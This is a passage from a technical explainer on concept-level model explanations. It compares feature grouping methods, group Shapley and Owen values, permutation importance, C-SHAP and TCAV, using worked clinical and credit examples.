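All five models predicted about equally well, but the first model's scores for x₁ and x₂ were about ten times as far off as its predictions, because it split the credit between the two variables when the formula uses only one. Grouping them removed nearly all of this error. The test was an ideal case, though, since the pair was independent of x₃ by design.

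Grouping helped less with real data on credit card customers, where the models used 20 variables to predict default. One cut of the tree gave 12 groups. The six monthly bill amounts formed one group, and six months of repayment status formed three pairs of neighbouring months. The customer's credit limit ranked above each bill amount but below the six bills together, so grouping changed which factor looked more important. The researchers also compared two types of model at four cuts. Group scores differed less between the models than single-variable scores did, but the total difference in scores did not fall to about the size of the difference in predictions until the tree was cut into six groups. Six groups may be too few for a lender that has to give applicants specific reasons.

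### Concept Tree on economic data

Variables that depend on each other cause similar trouble in a *surrogate*, a simple model that people read in place of the complicated one it imitates. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) tested a remedy on FRED-MD, a public database of 134 monthly US economic indicators. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to classify months by whether the unemployment rate had fallen. It was right 82% of the time. They then trained a single small decision tree to copy the forest's answers.

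Concept Tree builds on an older algorithm called TREPAN, which grows a decision tree whose branches can each combine several conditions, such as "all three of these are true". TREPAN can take those conditions from any variables, but Concept Tree requires all the conditions at one branch to come from the same group of variables. It finds the best test within each group and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes.

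The researchers tried two sets of groups. The database's documentation supplied eight categories, including the labour market, housing and prices. The other set came from correlations: a variable joined a group only if its correlation with every member was at least 0.9 in either direction, and variables that matched nothing stayed alone. The table shows fidelity, the percentage of months for which the small tree gave the same answer as the forest:

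| Conditions at each branch | Expert groups | Correlation groups | No groups (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 71 | 74 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 72 |
| 5 | 73 | 71 | 71 |

The margins of error ranged from 2 to 9 points, so the experiment doesn't show that any version is better. Renard and colleagues call it preliminary. All the trees were also rather poor copies of the forest, since even the best gave a different answer from the forest in about one month in four. One possible reason is that Concept Tree could use each group only once on any path from the top of the tree to an answer.

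The trees themselves are better evidence for grouping. In the TREPAN tree, one branch below the top began with growth in "Civilian Employment" and the other with growth in "All Employees: Total nonfarm". A reader might look for an economic reason for the difference, but the correlation groups put the two variables together, which suggests that either could have been used. With the expert groups, the top branch was labelled "Labor Market". Economic experts judged this easier for people to read, but there was no controlled comparison of readers.

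### Learning groups while the model trains

Correlations between variables take no account of what the model predicts. Two measurements can be unrelated across patients and still matter mainly in combination. Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*, therefore let a neural network form its groups while it learned to predict outcomes in intensive care. The method works as follows:

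1. Each variable has its own small layer, which turns a reading such as heart rate into a list of numbers called an embedding. The layer's weights are the same for every patient and every hour, so they describe how the network treats that variable in general.
2. An algorithm such as K-means clusters the variables by these weights. Variables with similar weights go into the same group.
3. A separate part of the network processes each group. The network then combines the results and follows them over time to make a prediction.
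4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the prediction error. The algorithm recalculates the groups after each adjustment, so a variable can move to another group.

Groups that changed too often would give the network nothing steady to learn from. The researchers therefore moved each group's centre only part of the way at each update, and added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (average spread within groups / average distance between groups)

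The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which favours compact groups that are far apart.

Some versions also allowed *soft membership*, in which a variable can belong to several groups. This suits measurements such as body fluid levels, which are relevant to both the heart and the kidneys. The algorithm scores how well a variable fits each group, divides each score by the variable's highest score, and assigns the variable to every group whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If a variable scores 0.6 for one group, 0.5 for another and 0.1 for a third, the ratios are 1, 0.83 and 0.17. With a threshold of 0.8, it joins the first two groups.

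Sergeev and colleagues first tested whether the method could find groups built into artificial data. The data had six variables in three pairs, and the outcome depended on the product of the variables in each of two pairs. They measured success with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. The method averaged 0.23 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so it found the right groups in some runs and missed them in others. Clustering the raw data without training a network did no better than chance, with averages from −0.24 to 0.04. The true groups scored slightly below random ones on a common measure of how compact and separate clusters are, so a high score on that measure can be misleading.

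The main experiments used two hospital datasets, HiRID and MIMIC-III. Results are given as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches many of the true cases with few false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of cases in which the event occurs. The circulatory failure models predicted failure within the next eight hours, and the decompensation models predicted death within the next 24 hours. The mortality models used data from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay to predict death by the end of the stay.

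| Groups | HiRID circulatory failure | HiRID mortality | MIMIC-III decompensation | MIMIC-III mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.605 | 0.387 | 0.512 |
| By type of measurement | 0.402 | 0.627 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| By organ system | 0.406 | 0.623 | 0.374 | 0.526 |
| Best learned groups | 0.403 | 0.631 | 0.386 | 0.525 |

Learned groups did about as well as expert groups, and both usually beat no groups. But the differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three training runs. The bottom row also slightly overstates how well learned groups did, because it takes the best of five versions for each task. The researchers compared the two expert groupings and five learned versions with the ungrouped model on all four tasks. Only 7 of these 28 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and the grouped model was worse in two of those 7.

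Both of those were on the decompensation task, where organ groups lowered the score from 0.387 to 0.374. The best learned version started with four groups on this task and ended with every variable in one group. That was a sensible way to improve the predictions, but an explanation based on it would show only one bar for all the variables together.

A doctor helped the researchers interpret the other groups and found many clinically explainable, especially the small ones. For circulatory failure, three blood measurements each had their own group, including creatine kinase, which can signal muscle breakdown, and creatine kinase-MB, which can signal a heart attack. But the rest of the dataset's more than 200 variables went into two large groups that mixed vital signs, laboratory results and drugs for various organs. The researchers tried at most eight groups, which they think was too few.

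The groups for MIMIC-III mortality look odder. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up separate scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. The K-means version put the eye and verbal scores in one group with blood pressure and oxygen saturation, the motor score in another with height and glucose, and the total in a third with heart rate. The researchers named these groups "coma status", "hypoxia status" and "hemodynamic stability", but it is easier to think of such names after seeing the groups than to predict them beforehand. Another version of the algorithm scored almost the same, 0.523 against 0.525, with quite different groups. Good predictions therefore can't show that a particular set of learned groups is the right one. The groups themselves can be arbitrary, even though grouping was supposed to make the scores less so.

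### Asking a language model to propose groups

A language model can group variables from their names and descriptions, without patient or customer data, which is convenient for databases full of abbreviations. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a system for business customers with variables such as "producta_l1m", the average use of product A in the last month. A language model expands the abbreviations and sorts the variables at two levels. The lower level gives each variable's meaning, and the higher level joins related measurements from different periods.

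Few studies have tested the quality of such groups. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) compared groups proposed by GPT-4 with groups that people had made from patterns in the variables. It introduced a model called InterpretCC, which has a small network for each group and selects which networks to use for each prediction, so the explanation can list the groups used. On data from four courses, the two sets of groups gave about the same average accuracy. For one course, both raised accuracy by 10% over an ordinary model. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a quick first draft of the groups, but accuracy is a weak test of whether groups make sense, as the intensive-care results showed.

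In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the instructions for merging similar features require the language model to put every feature in exactly one group, invent no features and copy each name exactly. A program then checks that the answer follows these rules but, as with suggested ICD codes, it can't check whether the assignments are right. The instructions also ask for a short name and a one-sentence definition for each group, and advise against names that contain "and" unless no single name exists. That last rule is useful for human experts too, because "income and housing" may well be two concepts.

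Overlapping groups are a problem here too, because InterpretCC's explanations are faithful only if each variable belongs to only one group. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the model, suggests giving a shared variable its own group or merging the two groups. The thesis also recommends choosing groups based on what the user could do about them. A teacher might respond differently to "missed deadlines" and "low quiz scores", even if the same students have both problems.

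Language models can also group records instead of variables. In *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for grouping similar records, such as people with moderately raised insulin and a high body mass index. They then removed one group at a time and measured the effect on predictions. Groups that helped with some labels were useless or harmful for others, so a group with a sensible description may still not improve predictions. A developer could test proposed groups of variables in a similar way, by training a model with and without each one.

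### When expert and data-driven groups disagree

The stability result gives a practical rule for many disagreements, which is that a broad expert concept preserves stability as long as it doesn't split a cluster. This is because if clusters are independent of one another, any groups made by joining whole clusters are independent too. In the credit card data, repayment status formed three pairs of months, and a lender could join all three under "payment history" without losing stability. Anyone who wanted more detail could still use the smaller groups.

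The problem arises when two expert concepts divide a cluster, as when creatinine falls under "laboratory results" and dialysis under "treatments". The developer can check whether this matters by training the model several times, or with several methods, and comparing the charts. If one concept's bar grows as the other's shrinks while the predictions barely change, the split between them is arbitrary, and a combined "kidney disease" bar would be more reliable. If the bars stay about the same, the developer has little reason to give up categories that doctors already know.

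Some clusters match no expert concept because their variables are related only through local habits. For example, a hospital might order two unrelated tests for everyone it admits at night. Grouping the tests would stabilise the scores, but naming the group after a disease would mislead doctors. A plain label such as "night admission tests" would be more accurate.

Learned groups need more caution, because they describe how one model uses its variables. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) defines a concept as a set of features that the model uses as one unit, whether or not people immediately understand it. The paper treats agreement with experts as evidence that the model reasons soundly, but agreement may only mean that the variables are strongly correlated. An unfamiliar group deserves an expert's attention if it keeps appearing across training runs and algorithms. If it appears only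 once, like a group that joins height with part of a coma scale, it is more likely an accident of training.

In the intensive-care tests, models using familiar organ groups were almost as accurate as models using learned groups, except on the decompensation task. Even for that task, the developer could train the model without groups and use the organ systems only in the explanation.

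## Computing how much a concept contributed

Once the mapping is ready, the developer still has to decide how to score each concept. Adding up the features' scores seems natural, and so does treating the whole concept as if it were one feature. These two calculations can disagree about which concept matters most, and they do for the invented risk score

f = 5a − 4b + 2c + 6abc

As before, the patient has heart failure (a), takes the heart drug (b) and has kidney disease (c), and scores 9. The developer puts a and b under "heart" and c under "kidney".

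### Three calculations on one score

The *summed Shapley value* of a concept G is the total of its features' Shapley values:

summed value of G = Σ over all i in G of φᵢ

With the Shapley values calculated earlier (7, −2 and 4), heart scores 5 and kidney scores 4.

The *group Shapley value* treats each concept as a single player, whose features are either all present or all absent. With m concepts, the formula is

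φ_G = Σ over all sets T of other concepts of [ |T|! · (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with concepts in place of features. Here |T| counts concepts, and v(T) is the output when only the features of the concepts in T are present. With two concepts, every weight is 1/2. The score is 0 with neither concept, 1 with heart alone (5 − 4), 2 with kidney alone and 9 with both. So:

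heart = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (9 − 2) = 4

kidney = ½ · (2 − 0) + ½ · (9 − 1) = 5

Both methods divide up all 9 points, but kidney is now ahead.

The group calculation gives no scores for single features. The *Owen value*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, supplies them by dividing each concept's group Shapley value among its features. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe it as applying the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within them. For feature i in a concept G with g features, the formula is

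ωᵢ = Σ over all T, Σ over all K ⊆ G without i of [ |T|! · (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |K|! · (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ K) ]

T is again a set of other concepts, and K is a set of other features from the same concept. For the two heart features every weight is ½ · ½ = ¼, so each Owen value is a plain average of four changes:

| Already present | Change from a | Change from b |
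|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −4 |
| The other heart feature | 5 | −4 |
| Kidney disease | 5 | −4 |
| Kidney disease and the other heart feature | 11 | 2 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **−2.5** |

Kidney has only one feature, so its Owen value equals its group Shapley value, 5. The Owen values of the heart features add up to heart's group Shapley value, 4.

| Method | a | b | Heart | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
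| Summed Shapley value | 7 | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| Group Shapley value | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| Owen value | 6.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 5 |

The ranking flips because of the 6 points that appear only when all three features are present. Without those points, heart would score 1 and kidney 2 under every method. The ordinary Shapley value splits the 6 points equally among the three features, so heart gets 4 and kidney gets 2. The group Shapley value splits them equally between the two concepts, so each gets 3. Summing Shapley values over features therefore favours the concept with more features in the interaction, so splitting a feature in two can change the chart.

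Neither split is more faithful to the score, because removing any one of the three features removes all 6 points. A developer could instead give the interaction its own bar and show heart 1, kidney 2 and the combination 6. That is probably the clearest way to show this patient's score, but it becomes impractical with many concepts, since ten concepts form 45 pairs as well as larger combinations.

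### What the group value depends on

A less obvious drawback of the group Shapley value is that a concept's score can change when other features are regrouped. Merging two other features raised the score for kidney disease from 4 to 5, even though kidney disease remained a single feature. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, because regrouping changes the calculation. If a hospital revises its heart categories, the kidney bar may grow even though the model hasn't changed. Summed values don't have this problem, because a concept's total depends only on its own features.

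The Owen value can also give different amounts of credit to equally necessary features. All three features are needed for the 6 points, but a and b get 1.5 each and c gets 3, because a and b share a concept. Naudot and colleagues list equal treatment of such features as the only standard fairness condition in their comparison that the Shapley value meets and the Owen value doesn't.

Other definitions give different answers. *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) lists several ways to extend the Shapley value to groups, including merging a group into one player. In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025), Kępczyński and Skibski object that merging ignores interactions within the group, and they propose the Union Shapley value instead. It counts one feature's share of each interaction, however many of the group's features take part. Heart then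 gets 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 and kidney gets 2 + 2 = 4. These add up to 7 rather than 9, so the Union Shapley value is better for finding the group whose loss would do the most damage than for dividing up a prediction.

The simplest measure is how much the score changes when you remove a concept. Without the heart features, this patient's score falls by 7, from 9 to 2, and without kidney disease it falls by 8, from 9 to 1. These numbers are easy to explain to a doctor, but they add up to 15 rather than 9 because each removal takes away the same 6 points. They therefore don't belong in a chart whose bars should add up to the prediction.

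### When summing and grouping agree

Jullum and colleagues proved that the summed and group values are equal if two conditions hold:

1. The model is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, with no interaction between concepts.
2. Features in different concepts are statistically independent.

Interactions and correlations between features in the same concept are not a problem. Each concept's score is then the value of its own part for this person minus that part's average. The researchers acknowledge that real data rarely meet these conditions.

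The conditions are stricter than necessary. If the features are independent, an interaction between only two of them never causes a disagreement, because when they belong to different concepts, each feature gets half the interaction and so does each concept. A disagreement requires either correlation between concepts or an interaction of three or more features that the concepts share unevenly, such as 6abc.

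The team's simulations mostly fit this account. They used ten features in three or five groups and measured the average gap between the two kinds of score over 100 test cases. With a linear model, the gap grew as the features became more correlated, and multiplying features from different groups did not widen it. The gap was larger with three groups than with five. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small when the groups were weakly correlated, which is a good reason to group strongly correlated features together.

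A model with curved interactions between groups produced a large gap even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each of those interactions involved only two features, so exact calculations should have agreed. Jullum and colleagues estimated the values from 1,000 random draws, and sampling error may explain the gap.

### Cost, and what the examples show

Grouping also greatly reduces computation. An exact Shapley value for one of 50 features is a sum of 2⁴⁹ terms, about 560 trillion. If the features are grouped into five concepts, the value for one concept is a sum of only 2⁴ = 16 terms. Owen values take more computation than group values but are still manageable. If each of the five concepts has ten features, one feature's Owen value needs 2⁴ · 2⁹ = 8,192 terms.

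Many developers already have a score for every feature, and fast methods for computing these scores exist for some kinds of model, including those built from decision trees. Developers can add the scores up under several mappings in seconds, and no concept's total will change because of how they grouped the other features. It is therefore a little too strong to say, as Jullum and colleagues do, that there is no reason to prefer summing. Their objections are that it takes longer and that the totals are not true Shapley values for the groups.

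Other drivers in the car insurance example show what three group values can and can't explain. The researchers trained their model on 10,302 records, and its average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. For a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work, personal information raised the prediction most, which the researchers found unsurprising given her commute and her two children who drive. But for a 50-year-old woman who commuted 42 miles and had no children at home, personal information lowered the prediction. Her commute may still have raised it, with her other personal details outweighing the effect, but checking this would require Owen values or another finer calculation. For a 37-year-old father with ten licence points and a revoked licence, track record accounted for most of the increase, which is informative enough without further detail.

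Grouping is almost unavoidable with genetic data. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* (2021), Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas used measurements of 22,283 genes from 127 people, 85 of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. They grouped the genes into 50 published gene sets and trained a model on data from 100 people. The model used 45 genes from 23 of the sets. Calculating exact scores was inconvenient even for 23 groups, so the researchers estimated them from 5,000 combinations of groups.

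They also suggest a compromise for smaller models: leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped and grouping the rest. An insurer could show "licence revoked" as its own bar beside three bars for broader groups.

### What it means for a concept to be absent

The invented score used 0 for absent features, but real explanations usually use values from data. The choice is again between the marginal method, which many researchers call *interventional*, and the conditional method, which uses only values that fit the features present. This choice matters most when concepts are correlated.

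Heart failure and kidney disease often occur together. Under the conditional method, the heart bar would include whatever the patient's heart features suggest about the kidneys. This could help a researcher who wants to know what heart disease implies about risk, but it could mislead a developer checking whether the model uses the kidney codes at all. Miroshnikov and colleagues similarly use the conditional method for scientific questions and the marginal method for explaining the model itself.

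The marginal method is also easier to apply in practice. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* notes that researchers broadly agree on how to estimate marginal values but use many different approaches for conditional ones. Jullum and colleagues, who prefer the conditional method, needed a different estimation technique for each of the three datasets in their practical paper.

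The explanation also depends on whose records supply the replacement values for left-out features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. A doctor would probably find the second comparison more useful, since the patient can't change his age.

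The comparison group can matter more than the choice between summing and grouping. In the earlier comparison with a person who has neither disease but already takes the heart drug, the drug is present in every combination, so the three-way interaction reduces to one between heart failure and kidney disease. Heart scores 8 and kidney 5 whether the developer sums or groups. If half the comparison records are like this and half have no features, summing gives averages of 6.5 for heart and 4.5 for kidney, and grouping gives 6 and 5. Heart ranks first both ways, so the flipped ranking came partly from comparing the patient with someone who has none of the features.

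### Concepts that overlap or leave features out

The formulas above assume that every feature belongs to exactly one concept, but medical codes and genes often belong to several or to none. Chen, Lundberg and Lee propose a *group rescale rule* for such cases. It starts with the summed value of each concept, collects the features that belong to no concept in a residual group, and multiplies everything by the same factor:

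adjusted value of G = summed value of G × (total of all features' values ÷ total of all groups' summed values)

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make the total less accurate, but the purpose is clear from the text.

In the earlier example of the shared code I11.0, the hypertension and heart failure bars were 4 and 5, which add up to 9, but the true total was 6. Multiplying each bar by 6/9 gives adjusted values of about 2.7 and 3.3.

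The rule is quick, but it has two weaknesses. First, it shrinks even concepts that share no features with others. If the same patient also had 3 points from diabetes, the factor would be 9/12 and the diabetes bar would fall to 2.25, although its codes belong to no other concept. Second, and worse, the rule can inflate the bars when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose two concepts share a feature worth −3, and their other features are worth 8 and −1. Their summed values are 5 and −4, which add up to 1, while the true total is 4. The factor is therefore 4, and the bars become 20 and −16.

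The group Shapley formula handles both cases better, if the developer counts a shared feature as present whenever at least one of its concepts is. In the first case, it gives hypertension 2.5 and heart failure 3.5, and leaves diabetes at 3. In the second, it gives 6.5 and −2.5. For simple sums like these, this is the same as splitting each shared feature's contribution evenly between its concepts. An even split is a convention, but it doesn't affect unrelated concepts or inflate the bars.

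The residual group is worth keeping under any method. Chen, Lundberg and Lee applied their rule to models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast tumour stage from gene activity, using published lists of genes that work together. The residual bar showed how much of each prediction came from genes outside those lists. Before training, the researchers in the bowel disease study removed all but the 6,965 genes in the 50 sets. The explanation covered everything in the model, but the model could not learn from the other 15,000 or so genes.

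Chen, Lundberg and Lee support their results by citing earlier studies that link the highlighted gene groups to each disease. This makes the explanations plausible, but the method could still overstate or understate how much a plausible group contributed.

### Several levels at once

A reader may want to start with a broad concept and then see what it contains. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, describe a *level structure* that allows this. The bottom level contains single features, and each higher level merges groups from the one below. In their car-rating example, three features form "comfort", "comfort" and one more feature form "tech", and "tech" and "price" together cover the whole car.

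The scores of a group's features should add up to the group's score. They may not if the features are given ordinary Shapley values and the group is given a group value. A reader who opened a heart bar of 4 would then find feature scores of 7 and −2, which add up to 5. Owen values avoid this problem by giving the features 6.5 and −2.5, which add up to 4. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend Owen values to any number of levels by dividing each group's score among its subgroups, then dividing those scores again. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses such a hierarchy to explain image models, where the groups are nested regions of pixels. Nesting also reduces computation. In a small example from that paper, six features form groups of two, three and one, and scoring a feature in the group of two takes eight comparisons instead of the usual 32.

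This approach suits time series well. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) explains forecasts of electricity demand. It first scores demand over the seven previous days as one player alongside other inputs, then divides that score among the days.

Levels can also match the boundaries between companies. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated a lender whose model uses a credit score from one firm and a fraud score from another. The lender calculates how much each score contributed to its model's output, and each firm divides its score's contribution among the features in its own model. The applicant can learn that a recent missed payment mattered without any firm revealing its model.

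Patil and Främling use a different measure, *contextual importance*. They vary a concept's features, hold everything else fixed, and measure how far the output can move as a share of its full range. In one example, a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic gave an eight-year-old boy in first class a 63.6% chance of survival. The number of siblings or spouses aboard had an importance of 0.256 and the number of parents or children 0.244, while "family", which combined them, had 0.498. "Wealth" had 0.388, slightly more than the 0.378 that its two features add up to. The differences are small here, but Patil and Främling stress that a concept's importance is not generally the sum of its parts.

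This measure shows how much a concept could matter, even when its features currently push the prediction in opposite directions. For this boy, having no siblings aboard was very favourable and having no parents aboard was very unfavourable, so the family's net influence was close to zero, which the paper suggests could mislead readers. The measure doesn't divide the prediction into parts, so it complements Shapley values rather than replacing them. The paper doesn't test whether readers understand the levels, so the question in its title remains open.

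### Importance across a whole model

A bank that is deciding whether to keep buying employment data needs to know how much the data improve its predictions overall, and the explanation of one applicant can't show that. *Group permutation importance* is a common answer. The developer shuffles all of a concept's columns together, so that each person receives someone else's complete set of values, and measures how much the error rises:

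importance of G = average error with G shuffled − average error with the original data

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, point out that shuffling a group's features together preserves the relationships among them. Adding up the features' separate importance scores doesn't give the same result. Suppose a model's prediction, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, is always right, x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, and each variable has variance 1. Shuffling any one variable raises the mean squared error by 2. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together raises it by 8, twice the total of their separate scores.

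*From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which estimates bicycle traffic across a city, uses grouped shuffling because when only one feature changes, the model still has all the others, including close substitutes. According to the paper, the resulting scores are comparable only within one model.

When concepts are correlated, shuffling one creates highly implausible cases, such as a dialysis patient with perfect kidney tests. The model has seen few such cases, so its errors on them may reveal little about the concept's contribution. Retraining the model without the concept avoids this problem, but it takes longer and measures how well a model can predict without the concept rather than how the existing model uses it.

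Au and colleagues also distinguish between how much a group adds when the model already has all the others and how well the model would predict from that group alone. If laboratory results and treatments both reveal kidney failure, removing either one and retraining reduces accuracy only slightly, though each might predict well alone. Dropping both because of their low scores would remove the information they share and reduce accuracy much more. Shapley values can divide the model's accuracy among the groups, which gives each group some credit for shared information.

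### Do credit features need group values?

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) argues that summed values can give unreasonable explanations in finance. Its main example is late payments, which lenders often record in separate features according to how overdue they are. If a borrower falls further behind, the contribution of late payments should not shrink, but it can when it is calculated as a sum.

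In one example, the probability of default is σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where σ converts any number into a probability. The first two features describe late payments, and the third lowers the risk. When x₁ rises from 2 to 4 and the others stay at 2, the sum of the two late-payment features' individual values falls from about 1.3 to about 1.2, while the value computed for them as a group stays at 1.

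The group calculation always compares the model's output with all of the late-payment features to its output with none of them. If the model treats later payments as riskier, a worse record can only raise the output with the features and doesn't affect the output without them, so the bar can't shrink. Summing the features' individual contributions also includes comparisons in which one late-payment feature is already present when the other is added. In those comparisons, a worse record can raise the starting output and leave less for the second feature to add.

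How a lender stores the data can also change a summed value. One lender might count payments less than three months late and those more than three months late. Another might count all late payments and those more than three months late, which gives the same information. In one example, the summed value for late payments is about 1/2 under the first system and 2/3 under the second, while the group value is 1/2 under both.

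Chen, Chen and Ye found a similar problem in a public credit dataset with ten features. They took an applicant with nine late payments and delayed one of them by another month. The summed value for late payments fell, but the total of the Owen values did not.

The mathematical point is correct, but the examples make the problem look more general than it is. All of the paper's small invented models are logistic regressions, which compute a simple sum and then use σ to convert it into a probability. If the lender explains that sum, called the log-odds, instead of the probability, the conflict disappears. In the first example, the late-payment bar rises from 40 to 60 under both methods. In the second, both storage systems give the same total. More complex models can have interactions on the log-odds scale too, so the lender should still check for them, but changing the scale may be enough.

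The test on real data compares only two versions of one applicant, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The baseline is a person with a value of zero for every feature, including age and income, and a more realistic baseline might give different results. The guarantee relies on fixed values for absent features, so it may not hold under the conditional method, where a worse payment record can change what the method assumes about the applicant's other features.

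Group values don't depend on how a lender records the features *within* a concept, but they do depend on how it groups everything else. *Why Groups Matter* makes a good case for group values when several features restate the same facts, as late-payment counts do. The case is weaker for a loose concept such as "personal information", where nobody has a clear expectation of how the concept's bar should move. The paper acknowledges that an extra late payment need not raise the combined score of late payments and income.

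### Choosing a calculation

The best calculation depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Calculation | Result for the invented score |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each concept contribute to this prediction? | Group Shapley value | Heart 4, kidney 5 |
| Which features account for a concept's contribution? | Owen value | Heart failure 6.5, drug −2.5 |
| How do existing feature scores add up under a new mapping? | Summed Shapley value | Heart 5, kidney 4 |
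| How much would the score fall without the concept? | Removal | Heart 7, kidney 8 |
| How much comes from the two concepts together? | Interaction | 6 |
| Which concepts does the model need in order to predict well? | Group permutation importance | Requires outcomes for many patients |

For a chart that explains one person's prediction, a sensible default is to use group values for the concepts and Owen values for the features within them, as long as the mapping stays fixed. The developer should also calculate the summed values if practical. The choice hardly matters to the reader if both methods rank the concepts in the same order. If the rankings differ, the developer should look for a large interaction or a strong correlation between concepts and tell the reader about it, instead of relying on one formula's ranking.

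## When a concept has to be computed or learned from the inputs

Since no lookup table can turn pixels or sensor readings into concepts, developers have three main options. They can calculate a concept from the raw data with a fixed formula, look for it inside a trained network, or train a new model that has to predict concepts before its final output. The options differ in how much labelling they need and in whether they explain the existing model or replace it.

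### Calculating concepts from a time series

A rising trend runs through a whole recording, so an explanation that scores each reading separately spreads the trend's contribution thinly over all of them. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, instead split the series into six parts and calculate a Shapley value for each part:

series = trend + level + scale × (slow changes + variance × rapid changes)

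The trend is the best-fitting straight line through the series, the level is the average, and the scale is the size of the largest swing. The variance describes how the size of the rapid changes varies over time. A program extracts the parts one after another, and the rapid changes are whatever is left at the end.

In a simplified example with three parts, the readings 18, 18, 20 and 24 have a level of 20, a trend of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a remainder of 1, −1, −1 and 1. To test the model without this trend, the program substitutes the trend of another record. If that trend is flat, the level and remainder stay the same and the readings become 21, 19, 19 and 21. C-SHAP makes such substitutions from 100 training records for every combination of parts, then averages the changes in output as in any group Shapley calculation. Six parts have only 64 combinations, so the calculation can be exact.

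C-SHAP needs no concept labels. It can explain an existing model as long as the program can recombine the parts into the original series. The developer can also train a new model that receives each part as a separate input. The parts then don't have to be recombined, so other summaries of the series can also serve as concepts.

Jutte and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft engines, where models used pressure readings to predict how many cycles an engine had left. The trend mattered most, which an explanation of single readings did not reveal. Other models used a sensor above the right knee to classify a person as standing, walking, sitting or lying. These models relied mainly on level and scale, which makes sense because the level reflects the angle of the knee and walking produces larger swings. Training on the parts instead of the raw series made little difference to accuracy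 on either task.

The choice of parts affects the explanation. For one knee recording and one model, scale was the most influential concept under the split above. The wavelet transform, a standard engineering method, instead assigned most of the influence to the smooth outline of the signal and little to its fast oscillations, probably because it divides the size of the swings among several parts. Jutte and colleagues say that the split should suit the audience and that engineers may prefer wavelets. But they set the details of their own split by eye and have not tested it with users. Substituting parts can also create a series that no real engine would produce. The marginal method has the same problem with correlated features.

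Many useful concepts can't be converted back into the original input. For example, a program can count the urgent phrases in an email, but it can't reconstruct the email from the count. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Latent SHAP, which needs a function from inputs to readable features but no exact function back. It can explain an existing model without access to the model's internals. The researchers checked its faithfulness on an artificial dataset and on dSprites, a collection of simple generated shapes, and demonstrated it on image, language and cybersecurity models. Without an exact function back, the method can't rebuild the input for each combination of concepts and run the model on it, so its scores are partly estimates. Good results on simple shapes don't guarantee that these estimates are accurate for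 emails.

### Finding a concept inside a trained network

Nobody has a formula for "striped" that works on every photograph, but people can easily find examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this to develop testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. About 30 images of the concept can be enough.
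2. A program runs both sets through the trained network and records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers for each image.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept's examples.
4. For each photo of a class, such as zebras, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.
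5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which it would.

In symbols:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos)

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for photo x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a zebra score. The gradient ∇h gives how strongly the zebra score responds to each unit in the layer, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient for one photo is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so this photo counts towards the TCAV score. If 80 of 100 zebra photos have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.8.

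A score of 0.8 means that the effect of stripes is positive on 80% of the photos, not that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. A tiny positive effect on every photo would give a score of 1, and the sum of different concepts' scores has no meaning. Kim and colleagues point out that users could measure the size of the effect instead.

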